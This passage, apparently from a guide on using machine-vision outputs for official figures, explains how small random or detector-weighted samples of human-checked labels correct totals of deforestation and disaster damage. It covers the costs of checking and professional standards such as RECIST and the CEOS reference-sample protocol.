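Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on the share of Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. For 1,596 parcels of land, they had predictions from satellite images and reliable labels gathered largely through field visits. In each of 100 trials, they used some of the labels and hid the rest. The satellite predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true share. The corrected intervals were reliable and narrower than those from the labels alone. Showing that any forest had been lost took 21 labels with the method and 35 without it.

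The correction works only if the checked cases are a random sample. If the agency checked the 100 tiles with the most reported damage, the average difference of 0.6 would be a poor guide to the average difference in the other 1,900. The correction also can't remove the reviewers' errors, so the corrected total will still leave out any damage that is invisible from above. Lu and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish a random set of reference labels with each map, and an agency that publishes a model's total could do the same with its checked tiles.

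A corrected total also doesn't identify the damaged buildings or give reliable figures for small areas. If the 2,000 tiles cover ten equal districts, each district has only about ten checked tiles. The margin of error for each district would be about 1.2 buildings per tile, more than half the average of 2.0.

### What checking costs

If people check everything, the model saves them little work, and after a disaster they may not have the time. To estimate a total, they can check a random sample instead. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the precision required, not on the size of the collection. If the area grew to 20,000 tiles with similar damage and similar errors, 100 random tiles would still give a margin of about 20%. At five minutes per tile, checking them would take a little over eight hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for the whole collection.

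Choosing the tiles more carefully can reduce the work further. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, tested this on satellite images of Palu, Indonesia, after the 2018 tsunami. A conventional damage detector, the winner of an international competition, was off by about 136% on the total number of damaged buildings. The researchers did not try to improve it. They used its counts to decide which tiles people should check, so that a tile with 40 reported buildings was twice as likely to enter the sample as one with 20. The estimate is then

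total = detector's total × average of (true count / detector's count) over the checked tiles

If the detector reports 10,000 damaged buildings and the ratio averages 0.4, the estimate is 4,000. Tiles where the detector found nothing also need a small chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out any damage it missed there.

This method needed about a third as many tiles as plain random sampling to get within 20% of the true total. Perez and colleagues estimate that it cuts labour about 12-fold, because people can check existing boxes faster than they can draw new ones. The labour estimate is less certain because it relies on timings from everyday photographs (9 seconds to check a box and 25.5 to draw one), and because checking boxes doesn't find buildings that have none.

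In a second test, on birds in weather radar images, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time, so an agency using it for a sensitive figure should check more tiles than the formula suggests.

Other methods choose which cases to check as they go. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes one that concentrates human effort on the cases where the model is least certain. Another, Active Measurement, updates the predictions as labels come in, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes its use for totals such as bird counts. But *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of one such method changed when it was compared with a simple stratified sample instead of a uniform one. Stratified sampling divides cases into groups by the model's scores and samples randomly within each group, much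 as mapmakers do. An agency should therefore try this simpler method first.

Every claim behind an action that can't be undone needs its own check, so checking a sample isn't enough. But there are usually far fewer such actions than images. A city that plans to demolish 50 buildings has to verify only those 50, even if the model searched 100,000.

### Standards that already cover these figures

Some professional standards specify how to produce a number, and a model's output must meet the same requirements to be used in the same way. Under the RECIST rules for cancer trials, for example, a model's statement that a tumour "grew by 22%" is not enough, because the doctor needs to know which lesions it measured and the total from every earlier scan.

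The advice on random reference samples in the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites' protocol also applies whether a classifier or a VLM made the map. In 2025, the American College of Radiology revised its practice parameter for communicating imaging findings, according to the references in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026). Verification is a separate step, because a wrong measurement can still reach the right doctor promptly.

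In intelligence analysis and human-rights investigation, a number often passes between several people, who can use it for different purposes. For example, an analyst flags a possible mass grave, a colleague quotes the flag in a briefing, and a reader takes the briefing as confirmation. Anyone who passes the number on should include its images, marks and dates, and a note of who checked it and for what purpose. Anyone who wants to use it for a more serious decision can then see which checks are still missing.
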